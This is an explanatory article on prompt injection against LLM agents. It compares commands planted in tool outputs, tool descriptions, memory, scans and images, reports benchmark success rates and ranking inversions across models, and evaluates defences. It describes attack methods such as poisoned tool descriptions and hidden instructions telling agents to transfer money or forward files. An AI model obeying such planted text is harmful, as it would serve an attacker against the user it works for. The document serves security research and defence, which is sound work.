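# Why attacks on language models that succeed through one input channel fail through another, and what this means for robustness claims

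## Input channels, attacks and how success is counted

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. Companies build these models into assistants that read mail, search files, browse the web and operate other software. An assistant that carries out a task through a series of such actions is called an agent. An input channel is a route by which information reaches the model, such as the user's message, a web page or a scanned letter. An attack that works through one channel often fails through another, so a model's resistance to attacks on one channel is weak evidence that it will resist attacks on the others.

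Programmers rely on a database's ability to separate commands from values to keep hostile input harmless. Respan (2026), a vendor of security tests for AI agents, notes that language models have no equivalent, because the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, documents and tool results all arrive as tokens in one stream, with no enforced boundary between them. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injected text, traces the weakness to the same design choice, which lets any sequence of tokens in the context window (the input a model can take into account at once) influence the model's next action. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, warns security staff against treating the problem as a new version of SQL injection, the classic attack on databases, because overlooking the differences can severely undermine their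 defences.

### One task and its many authors

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant, in one sentence, to check a printing firm's invoice against the contract, pay it if the two match, and write to the supplier. By the time the assistant pays, the model has processed material from many people, most of whom the employee has never met.

| Channel | What arrives during the task | Who can write to it |
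|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's standing rules for the assistant | The developer |
| Tool description | Notes on what the mail, search and payment tools do | The developer, or an outside firm whose tool the company has connected |
| Persistent memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, drawing on whatever it read then |
| User's message | The request | The employee, and the author of any text the employee pastes in |
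| Tool output | Emails from the inbox, the supplier's web page | Anyone who can write to the company or publish the page |
| Retrieved document | The contract, fetched from a shared drive | Anyone with editing rights on the drive |
| Image | The scanned invoice | The supplier, or whoever sent the scan |
| Speech | A voicemail about the delivery | Any caller |
| Intermediate reasoning | The model's own working notes | The model, under the influence of everything above |

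The contract reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to the model with the query. The scan requires a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images.

Most of these channels appear in the best-known public list of risks for such software, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit (OWASP, 2026). The list puts prompt injection first, as entry LLM01:2026. According to Respan's paraphrase of the entry, the input that alters a model's behaviour may be text typed by the user, an image, a sound recording, a video, material the system has fetched, the result of a tool call, something stored in persistent memory, or the model's own intermediate reasoning. The paraphrase does not list tool descriptions separately, but they deserve their own item because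 an outside firm may write them and the model reads them before it does any work.

Channels also differ in how much authority their contents should have. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the ranking in several vendors' documents: the system prompt is near the top, the developer's own tool specifications are a little below it, the user's message is in the middle, and tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages and uploaded files are at the bottom, with no authority. Text that the user merely quotes also belongs at the bottom. Tool descriptions that come through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, get no authority in this ranking, whereas *CausalArmor* (2026), which proposes a defence, treats tool specifications as trusted. It writes the agent's context at step *t* as C<sub>t</sub> = (U, H<sub>t</sub>, S<sub>t</sub>), where U is the user's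 request, H<sub>t</sub> the trusted material from the system's side and S<sub>t</sub> a set of untrusted passages, one for each tool result. A defence built on that division would not inspect a hostile tool description, because it would be part of H<sub>t</sub>.

"Channel" covers both who supplied the content and what form it takes, and the two can vary separately. If the printing firm moves a sentence from the body of its email to the attached scan, only the form changes. If the sentence appears in a tool description instead, it is still text, but its author and authority are different. Memory adds a delay between when content arrives and when it takes effect. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of OWASP's work on memory poisoning describes Cisco research in which a routine developer workflow in the coding assistant Claude Code turned into a persistent injection.

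### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input by which a user, who is the attacker, gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection consists of instructions planted in content the model processes, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. The injection is indirect when a third party plants the instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual case, in which an agent working on a user's legitimate task consults an outside source. The attacker never has to contact the agent. In a direct injection, someone types a message meant to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a customer-service bot reveal its system prompt.

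Sources disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the entry in the previous edition, classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two overlap but neither contains the other, because a jailbreak is defined by its goal and an injection by its method. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. If a model has no system prompt, a trick question sent to it can only be a jailbreak, since there are no instructions to override. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) classifies attacks by whether the source of an instruction has the authority to give instructions. The source has that authority in jailbreaks and direct injections, but not in indirect injections.

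That last criterion shows why a model can resist one attack well and the other poorly. To refuse a jailbreak, the model has to judge what the request is for. Instructions for making a pathogen, for example, are unacceptable whoever asks. To resist an indirect injection, it has to track where the request came from, because the request itself may be ordinary. "Forward the contract to this address" is a normal order from the employee but an attack when it appears at the bottom of a supplier's email. Training on harmful requests doesn't prepare a model for that email, because its wording isn't harmful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recounts two causes of such failures identified by an earlier benchmark, BIPIA: models struggle to distinguish information from instructions, and they often lack awareness that they should ignore instructions embedded in outside content. OWASP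 advised in 2025 that safeguards in system prompts and input handling can help against injection, while preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training.

Either skill can stop an attack in which a third party plants a request for forbidden content in a document. The model may refuse because the content is harmful or because it doesn't take instructions from the document, and we can't tell which from the number of failed attacks alone.

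Some attacks contain no command, so a model that has learned to spot suspicious commands would find none in them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes a shopper who claims a refund of $1,074.99 in the evidence for a dispute, although the order record authorises $899.99. The paper counts this as an injection because the user had designated the order record as the basis for the refund, so the shopper's evidence had no authority over the amount.

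### The four steps of an attack

Four things must happen before a planted command can do any damage. First, the payload (the attacker's text, image or sound as delivered to the system) must reach the model's context. A mail filter may drop the message, a document search may rank other files higher, or the agent may finish its task without opening the attachment. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore separates delivery from the injected prompt, so that testers can vary one while holding the other fixed.

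Next, the model must read the payload correctly, which is almost automatic with plain text but not with a blurred scan or a noisy recording. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes a case where an advertisement contains an instruction for the agent to transfer money, in lettering too small for people to notice. If the software shrinks the picture until the model can't read the lettering either, the attack fails, but nobody learns whether the model would have obeyed.

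In the third step, the model must obey the planted line, and the attack fails if the model either ignores the line or refuses. An assistant that ignores it still pays the invoice as the employee asked, while one that refuses may abandon the job, which blocks the employee's request along with the attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several injection channels, uses a language model to judge each run as compromised, not compromised or an outright refusal.

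Last, the agent must carry out the command. It may try to send the money but have no payment tool, or it may copy the account number incorrectly. Its available actions depend on the agent setting, which is the kind of work it is doing when attacked, such as coding, browsing or operating a computer. *Divide and Inject* (2026) counts an agent as compromised only if it acts on the malicious content, rather than just reading it. *DefenseComposer* (2026) separately records whether the attacker's exact goal was met, whether the user's task was completed, and whether the agent called any tool that changes something in the outside world. The third record catches partly completed attacks, but it must be interpreted carefully because a legitimate task may also require changing a file.

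A jailbreak goes through the same steps, but the user types the payload directly, so its arrival is rarely in doubt. The model carries it out by producing content that actually answers the forbidden request. Other schemes also count later stages of an attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adapts a framework from the study of malware and includes stages such as persistence and spread to other systems. Of twelve incidents it documents from 2024, five showed persistence and three showed spread.

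Because each step depends on the one before, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(arrives) × P(read, if it arrives) × P(obeyed, if read) × P(carried out, if obeyed)

The following figures for the supplier's planted command are invented. When the command is sent as text in an email, it arrives in 90% of cases. The model always reads it and obeys half the time, and the agent completes the action in 80% of the cases where the model obeys. The attack therefore succeeds in 36% of cases (0.9 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8). If the command is in a scan that the model reads correctly only a quarter of the time, the success rate falls to 9%, even though the model is just as likely to obey a command it has read. A later version that read scans more accurately would be easier to attack this way.

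### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. A test case usually pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and test environments such as AgentDojo provide sets of these cases. In the invented example, the email attack succeeds in 36 of 100 cases, so its ASR is 36%.

Putting the same command unchanged into the scan is an example of transfer, which means reusing an attack on a channel, system or model it was not made for. Its ASR is 9%. If the attacker revises the scan until the model reads the command in 80% of the cases where it arrives, the ASR rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 29%. This is an adapted attack, one revised or optimised against the channel or defence under test. Both figures are correct, but the 9% applies to an attacker who does not know or care that the assistant reads scans, and the 29%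 to one who does.

The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets before a case counts as resisted. If each try on each case had an independent 9% chance of success, ten tries would break 1 − 0.91<sup>10</sup>, or 61%, of the cases. If instead the same 9 of 100 cases always broke and the other 91 never did, ten tries would still break only 9%. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends largely on which step of the attack fails. Repeating the attack helps little if the model can't read the scan that carries the instruction, but will eventually work if the model follows the instruction on some runs and not on others.

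An attack's success rate depends heavily on the denominator, as results from public competitions show. Damianakis and Psounis count 148,514 distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject, an indirect injection contest, of which 1.4% achieved their objective. In a 2024 direct injection contest held by the SaTML conference, 4.9% of 47,682 submissions did. These rates are weak evidence of how many defences were beaten, because they are shares of submissions. A contestant who fails 99 times and then succeeds has beaten the defence with a success rate of 1%. The gap between the two rates also doesn't measure the difference between direct and indirect channels, because the contests had different tasks and contestants.

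Damianakis and Psounis state the attacker's problem formally. For an objective O, the attacker looks for the text x that achieves

sup<sub>x</sub> Pr[ J(R, O) = true ],

where R is the model's response to an input containing x, J is a judge that decides whether R meets the objective, and "sup" (supremum) denotes the highest probability that any choice of x can reach or approach. The probability is there because a model may answer the same input differently on different runs. A test with a fixed list of payloads gives a lower bound on this quantity, and possibly a very loose one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>250</sup> texts of 50 tokens, far too many for anyone to search. An adapted attack is an attempt to close some of the gap.

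Incident records cannot replace such tests. OWASP's project gathered 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list, and Respan reports that prompt injection dropped out of the top ten by raw count. It kept first place because the community vote carried three quarters of the weight. The project's leaders attribute the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. They may be right, but unnoticed attacks would also lower the count, and an incident database does not record how many attempts failed.

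### Robustness claims and three kinds of transfer

A robustness claim is about a particular system, attacker, set of channels and attack budget. For the office assistant, the claim might be that with its present model, tools and mail filter, an outsider who can send email but cannot edit the shared drive, and who gets ten tries per case, succeeds in at most 5% of cases through email text or attached scans. This claim does not cover attacks through tool descriptions or attacks by a colleague who can edit the drive. Respan advises testers to "report untested as untested" instead of counting it as a pass. Testers who cover several channels may report the highest ASR among them (the worst-case rate) or the share of cases in which an attack succeeded through at least one channel (the pooled rate). The choice of channel can even reverse which of two models ranks as safer (a ranking inversion).

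Evidence that an attack "does not transfer" can come from three different comparisons. Transfer between channels means that the system stays fixed and the payload enters by another route, as when the supplier's command arrives in a scan instead of an email. Transfer between systems built on one model means that the model and the channel stay fixed while the system prompt, tools, filters or permissions change. Two companies can license the same model and differ widely in what an email can make it do. Transfer between models means that only the model changes. Damianakis and Psounis, drawing on a large public competition, note that each model has its own pattern of weaknesses, which depends more on its family and training than on how capable it is.

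These are easy to mix up in an experiment. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in one product's chat window, pastes it into a document that another company's RAG assistant can fetch, and sees it fail. The channel and the surrounding system have changed, and perhaps the model has too. The attacker is also now an outsider instead of the user. The jailbreak may have failed because the search never fetched the document, because the second assistant is instructed to treat documents as data, or because its model would also refuse the same words in chat. Trying the jailbreak in the second product's chat window would test the last explanation, and checking the retrieval log would settle the first.

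## The same injected command in a tool's output and in its description

Suppose the office assistant uses a currency converter made by an outside firm that wants to plant a command. The firm can put the command in the converter's description or in the result the converter returns. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a poisoned description can take over an agent that never calls the poisoned tool, because the model reads every description to choose among its tools.

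In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how much an injected command's location matters. They put identical bytes in either a tool's output or its description, kept everything else the same, and tested 13 models from six providers.

### AgentDojo and the paired design

The experiment runs in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated workplace for agents. It has four suites of tasks, which cover banking, travel booking, the chat service Slack, and a "workspace" with email, a calendar and cloud storage. Each suite has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each pairing of a user task with a goal from the same suite is one test case, so banking's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 cases. The original release had 97 user tasks and 629 cases.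 Later versions have more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After an attack, a short program checks the state of the simulated world to decide whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. But these checks can also be wrong. Sakib and colleagues repaired three of the banking checks, which had missed some successful attacks. A version of AgentDojo in the U.S. Department of Commerce's data catalogue fixes other bugs and drops some low-quality tasks.

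In the standard version, the attacker controls none of the tools and hides the payload in realistic content that they fetch, such as the body of an email. Sakib and colleagues instead put some of the tools under the attacker's control. For each pair of user task and attacker's goal, they ran the agent once with the payload at the end of an attacker-controlled tool's output and once with it at the end of that tool's description. They set the temperature to zero, which minimizes variation in a model's answers between runs.

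Each model therefore faced the same cases through both channels. Five models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, faced 403 cases per channel, and the other eight faced 175, for a total of 6,830 attempts.

### Models that lean opposite ways

The following success rates are averages over the four suites, with the models in order of safety on tool outputs.

| Model | Tool output | Tool description | Safety rank on outputs | Safety rank on descriptions |
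|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 2 | 13 |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.7% | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | 4 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% | 9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | 10 | 11 |
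| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 12 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | 13 | 12 |

Averaged over all the models, 37.5% of attacks succeeded through tool outputs and 31.5% through tool descriptions, but some models had much larger gaps, in opposite directions. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. The largest gap in any suite was GPT-4.1's in Slack, where the payload worked in 24 of 25 cases as an output and in 1 of 25 as a description. GPT-5.4, from the same company as GPT-4.1, was more vulnerable through descriptions.

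To test whether the channel's effect depends on the model, Sakib and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions to all the attempts. Both predicted success from the model, the suite, the attacker's goal and the channel, but only the second let the channel's effect vary from model to model. The second regression fit better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036, where chance alone would produce about 12. Many attempts share a task, so they are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than this statistic suggests, but it would have to be far weaker to change the conclusion.

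The same analysis found that the pairing of model and attacker's goal mattered more than the pairing of model and channel. A model may readily forward a file but refuse to send money, wherever the command appears. Even a success rate for a single channel is therefore an average over a particular list of goals.

### Ranking inversions

If r<sub>out</sub> and r<sub>desc</sub> are a model's average success rates through outputs and descriptions, models *a* and *b* swap places in order of safety, and so form a ranking inversion, when

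sign(r<sub>out</sub>(a) − r<sub>out</sub>(b)) ≠ sign(r<sub>desc</sub>(a) − r<sub>desc</sub>(b)).

Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and 35 of them (44.9%) are inversions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39.7% to 52.6%.

The share of inverted pairs would be 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed rankings, and 50% on average for unrelated ones, which here means 39 pairs, give or take about 8. The observed 35 is therefore consistent with a model's rank on outputs carrying no information about its rank on descriptions, though 13 models are too few to rule out a weak relation. A company that chose between two of these models by their output scores would have learned almost nothing about which was safer against a hostile toolmaker.

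Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these changes in ranking, even though Slack has only 25 cases for most of the models, so one case moves the rate by four points. When the channel is fixed and the suite changes, about one pair of models in five swaps places (between 12% and 28%, depending on the suites and the channel). When the suite is fixed and the channel changes, the share is 38.5% in travel, 48.7% in Slack, 55.1% in banking and 57.7% in workspace. Noise affects both comparisons about equally, so most of the difference must come from the channel.

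A count of inversions ignores the size of the differences. Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B count as an inversion although their output rates differ by only 0.2 points, which is too little to be meaningful with samples of this size. The count also depends heavily on two extreme models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1, at least one of which appears in 19 of the 35 inversions. Among the other eleven models, 16 of 55 pairs (29%) are inverted, well below the 50% expected from a random order. The output ranking therefore probably carries over in part for models whose rates differ less between the two channels.

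### How much an output test misses

A buyer may care less about the order of the models than about whether a model is much weaker than its score suggests. For each suite, Sakib and colleagues took the higher of a model's two success rates, averaged these over the suites to get R<sub>worst</sub>, and subtracted the average rate for outputs:

E = R<sub>worst</sub> − R<sub>out</sub>.

E is the amount by which a test of outputs alone understates the risk. Its mean over the 13 models is 9.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 21.1, but its median is 1.4. Gemini-3-Flash, at 65.8 points, and GPT-5.4, at 29.4, account for most of the mean. Mistral-Small is next at 8.7. Without the top two, the mean is 2.1 points, and part of that is probably noise, because the higher of two noisy measurements is on average too high.

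For most of these models, testing only tool outputs gives a result close to the worse of the two. The exceptions are GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, the only models with attack success rates of 10% or less in the output test. Both have rates well over 10% when the command is in the tool's description. A company that accepted only models with output rates of 10% or less would therefore have chosen the two with the most misleading scores.

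The measure starts from tool outputs because most benchmarks put their attacks there. Testing only the descriptions would have done worse, missing 15 points on average and 48 for GPT-4.1.

### Predicting the riskier channel

If the same channel were consistently riskier for a given model, testers could identify it once and then concentrate on it. Sakib and colleagues tested this by using three suites to decide which channel was riskier for each model, then checking that choice on the fourth. They repeated this with each suite left out in turn. The choice was right in 76.9% of the 52 combinations of model and suite, with an interval from 59.6% to 92.3%.

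The rule was right in 40 of 52 cases (77%), which is better than a coin toss, but a tester who always guessed that outputs were the riskier channel would have been right about 65% of the time. The rule's accuracy also varied widely between models. It was right in 31 of 32 cases for eight of the models, but in only 9 of 20 for the other five, which is no better than guessing. It was wrong about Qwen3-32B in all four suites.

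An attacker who followed the rule would have succeeded in 44.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for one who always used outputs and 46.5% for one who knew the better channel in advance. The interval for the 6.6-point gain over always using outputs runs from −1.5 to 18.2, so it includes zero. It is wide because there were only 13 models and the researchers resampled whole models, which is the right approach for drawing conclusions about untested models.

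Results from one company's models did not help predict whether another company's models were more vulnerable to commands in a tool's output or in its description. When Sakib and colleagues made this prediction using only other companies' models, the attacker's success rate fell to 30.5%, lower than when the attacker always put the command in the output.

A small replication also raises doubt about whether a model stays more vulnerable through the same channel when the setup changes. It tested four models in four scenarios, with five repetitions of each, using native function calling, an interface through which a model issues structured requests to tools. Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable through descriptions, with attack success rates of 0% through outputs and 100% through descriptions. GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable through outputs, at 100% and 50%. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had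 been much more vulnerable through outputs in AgentDojo, now had rates of 25% through outputs and 75% through descriptions. With only four scenarios, this change may be due to which ones the researchers chose. A model's more vulnerable channel may also depend partly on how the surrounding software presents the tools, in which case a company would have to test the model on its own system.

### What changes along with the channel

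The same payload always reaches the agent when it is in a tool's description, which the agent receives at every turn, but reaches it from the tool's output only if the agent calls that tool. Since Sakib and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, an attempt in which the agent never called the attacker's tool would count as an attack the model resisted. None of the 403 output attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. The model may have read the payload each time and ignored it, or it may sometimes have done the task without fetching the payload at all. A log of which payloads entered the context would distinguish these two explanations.

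In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), a study of attacks through tool descriptions, some attacks on GPT-5 failed because the model and the tools did not work together properly, so the agent never reached the behaviour under test. Those failures don't show whether GPT-5 would have followed the injected command.

The wording may also favour descriptions. The payload presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must do before it can rely on the tool. This is plausible in a description, but the agent sees an output only after it has already used the tool. Wording can't fully explain the results, though, because nine of the 13 models had higher attack success rates on outputs.

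Sakib and colleagues varied the wording, but only in descriptions and only for two leading models that are more vulnerable to injected commands there than in outputs. The full payload succeeded in 42.2% of cases. Removing any one part of its framing raised the rate to between 46.7% and 58.3%, and the bare instruction with no framing still worked in 21.7%. So the weakness of those two models does not depend on one phrase. The test does not show whether GPT-4.1 would resist a differently worded description as well as it resisted this one, and the researchers list their use of a single family of payloads as a limitation.

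Attackers also need different access for the two channels. According to *Log-To-Leak*, an attacker can poison a description only if a user or developer connects the agent to a server the attacker controls. A review before installation or a list of approved tools can prevent that. The usual attack through outputs only requires sending an email. In the paired experiment, however, the attacker owns the tool in both conditions, so the results show where a hostile toolmaker should put a command. They are weaker evidence about an outsider whose message passes through a legitimate email tool, partly because such a message sits among other content instead of at the end of the tool's reply.

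Even for the toolmaker, success depends on which tool is poisoned. In a side experiment on descriptions, attacks with one poisoned tool succeeded 66.7% of the time when the tool was relevant to the user's task and 25.0% when it was irrelevant. Putting the payload in both the output and the description added nothing on average. The double attack matched or beat the better single channel in four of the eight combinations of model and suite, and did worse in the other four.

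### Attacks written for descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks designed for tool descriptions. It uses 353 real tools from 45 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, and 1,348 generated test cases in which a poisoned description is meant to make the agent misuse one of these tools. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

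Wang and colleagues also took payloads from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts its attacks in tool outputs, and moved them into tool descriptions. They tested only one model, Qwen3-8B. With step-by-step reasoning on, the transferred payloads succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for payloads written for descriptions. With reasoning off, the rates were 0.0% and 14.0%.

They suggest that the model tends to treat an instruction in a tool's output as the next thing to do because it is the newest thing in the context. The same sentence in a description is one line in a long, unchanging list, with no indication of when to act on it. They call this a hypothesis and did not test it separately. *MCP-ITP* (2026) nevertheless takes the sharp drop in such attacks' success as a reason to treat tool poisoning as a separate and harder kind of attack.

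The paired experiment suggests that a single payload can work in both places if its wording makes sense in both, as this one did against Mistral-Large (61.6% and 53.6%). The near-zero rates for InjecAgent's payloads therefore apply only to those payloads on one small model, and do not show that descriptions are hard to attack.

The results for GPT-4o-mini show how much the answer can depend on the attack. Attacks through tool descriptions succeed against it 6.7% of the time in the paired experiment and 61.8% of the time in MCPTox. The two studies use different tasks and scoring. MCPTox leaves out invalid answers and counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls a legitimate tool to do the damage. These differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of 55 points, and the most natural explanation is that the MCPTox payloads work better in descriptions. If so, the low description rates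 for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B may also be partly due to a payload that happened not to work on them.

The wording around a tool can also affect an agent's behavior when it contains no instruction. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment that added threatening words to tool names. In AgentDojo, where the tools are legitimate and the attack comes through their outputs, this changed the attack success rate by less than one point. The effect was larger in MCPTox, where a poisoned tool carries the attack. The new names also reduced agents' success by about five points on ordinary AgentDojo tasks that needed the renamed tool.

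### Why models might treat descriptions differently

Nobody has yet shown why one model obeys injected commands in tool descriptions while another obeys them in tool outputs. The published explanations are conjectures, and some contradict each other.

Sakib and colleagues suggest that models read descriptions as authoritative information about their tools and outputs as untrusted input. As evidence, they note that models openly refused 2.9% of output attacks and 1.0% of description attacks. The difference fits their idea, but refusals were too rare to explain much of the pattern. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) proposes nearly the reverse, that models treat descriptions as data, whereas a tool's output may legitimately tell the agent what to do next. The paper's attack uses the description only to get the agent to call the tool, and puts the instructions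 in the tool's output.

The authority account fits Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, while the reverse account and the idea that models favour whatever they read last both fit GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. No account that applies to all models alike can explain why the two pairs show opposite patterns.

Differences in training could explain why a model resists a command in a tool's output but sometimes follows the same command in its description. Companies have known about injection through outputs for years, and many train their models to resist it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows what such training data can look like. Its lowest level of authority consists of text in six formats, including web searches, database results and code output. None of the six is a tool description. A model trained on such examples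 might learn to resist commands in anything that looks like a tool's output but follow those in descriptions as often as before. That would produce the pattern seen in GPT-5.4, where attacks never succeeded through outputs but succeeded 29.4% of the time through descriptions.

This is also conjecture, because the models' makers don't publish their training data in enough detail to check it. The fairly recent Qwen3.5-Flash is weaker on outputs, so the pattern isn't simply that newer models resist injections in outputs better. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on injections in outputs alone and another on injections in both outputs and descriptions, then compare how well they resist injections in descriptions.

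### Defences that cover one text channel

Defences can have the same gap. Sakib and colleagues ran three of AgentDojo's defences on the banking suite with three models. Utility is the share of the user's tasks the agents completed without an attack.

| Defence | Success through outputs | Success through descriptions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
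| Marking untrusted text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request after every tool call, to remind the model of its task, cut successful attacks through tool outputs by more than 40% but did not reduce those through tool descriptions. The payload presents the attacker's goal as part of the user's task, which could explain why the reminder fails against descriptions, but not why it helps against outputs.

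To mark untrusted text, the software puts delimiters around each tool output and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Tool descriptions never get delimiters, so there is no reason to expect this defence to protect them. In this test, the marking barely helped with outputs either. Attack success through descriptions rose by about three points under both defences, which is too small a change to show that they made anything worse.

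With tool filtering, the model picks the tools it needs for the user's request before the agent begins, and the software withholds the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%, mostly because many attacks need a tool that can send or change something, while the user's task only requires reading. In the banking test, filtering stopped every attack through either channel, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the three models completed from 31 of 48 (64.6%) to 13 (27.1%). The lack of successful attacks is less impressive given that drop, because an agent with too few tools to do its job is also hard to misuse.

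The filter relies on honest tool descriptions. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the model as choosing its tools "before observing any untrusted data", which is true in the standard AgentDojo, where the descriptions are honest. If an attacker wrote one of them, however, the model reads the attacker's text while it is choosing. Earlier attacks such as ToolHijacker use descriptions to make a model select the attacker's tool. The payload in the banking test did not target the selection step, so we cannot infer from the result how well the filter would withstand an attack adapted to it. Even with honest descriptions, the filter cannot help when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tools, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of their cases.

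Newer defences often make the same assumption about descriptions. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injection, defines the results of tool calls as the only part of the context from outside the trusted system, much as *CausalArmor* does. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that works like a firewall between the agent and its tools, and reports attack success rates of 0%, or the lowest possible, on four benchmarks including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. A description reaches the model before the agent makes any call for the firewall to inspect. The firewall might still block a harmful call that the description led to, but benchmarks that put their attacks in outputs cannot test this.

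Protection for descriptions has to start earlier, when someone connects the tool. Wang and colleagues recommend scanning each description for suspicious commands at that point and isolating tools that come from unverified servers. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* proposes checking descriptions against what the tools' code does. Neither check would catch a command in an email that a legitimate, approved tool fetches later.

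## Injected text delivered as an image or as speech

When a command moves from a tool's output to its description, the model still receives it as text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) kept the command's location, wording and author the same but changed its form from text to image. Their software takes each document or tool result that an outsider might have written, draws it in black type on a white page, and gives the model the picture instead of the text.

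They propose this as a defence called Pictionary. If the office assistant used it, a supplier's email would reach the model as an image. Unlike a blurred scan, the images were legible enough for the models to do the user's task, and most failed attacks seem to have failed because the model didn't obey the injected instructions.

### Typed and drawn instructions in conflict

Zhang and colleagues began by writing 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no single answer can satisfy, such as replying in French and replying in German. Six models followed nearly all of the instructions when given one at a time, whether typed or in a picture. The researchers then gave each model both instructions in a pair at once, one typed and one in a picture, and varied which one was typed and which came first.

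Every model followed the typed instruction more often than the one drawn in an image. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. The ratio for Kimi-K2.6 is imprecise because each model answered only 420 such queries. Kimi-K2.6 must have followed the drawn instruction about once, and one more such answer would have halved the ratio.

The test shows that models can read and act on drawn instructions, but it gives less evidence about why they prefer typed ones. Text typed beside a picture is usually a request about the picture. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, turns this into a rule. Unquoted plain text in a user's message has the user's authority, while images have none unless someone with authority grants it. An OpenAI model that follows the typed instruction over the drawn one is therefore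 behaving as the company intends.

When sources conflict, the one a model follows does not show how much weight it gives each. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) examines text and pictures that disagree about facts. It finds that a model can follow the text even while giving visual evidence more weight, if the text is the stronger evidence.

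### Fixed attacks on ten models

The attack experiments use two benchmarks. In DirectInject, which Zhang and colleagues built, the user gives the model an article, a code snippet, a résumé or an email and asks for a summary and three facts. A command planted in the middle of the text asks for one of 14 unrelated tool calls, such as transferring money or deleting a file, which makes 56 cases. The attack succeeds if the model calls the tool the attacker wants, even with the wrong details. In AgentDojo, the second benchmark, an attack succeeds only if the model carries out the attacker's exact goal. The researchers used 130 AgentDojo cases and counted a case as broken if any of seven fixed templates succeeded.

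| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
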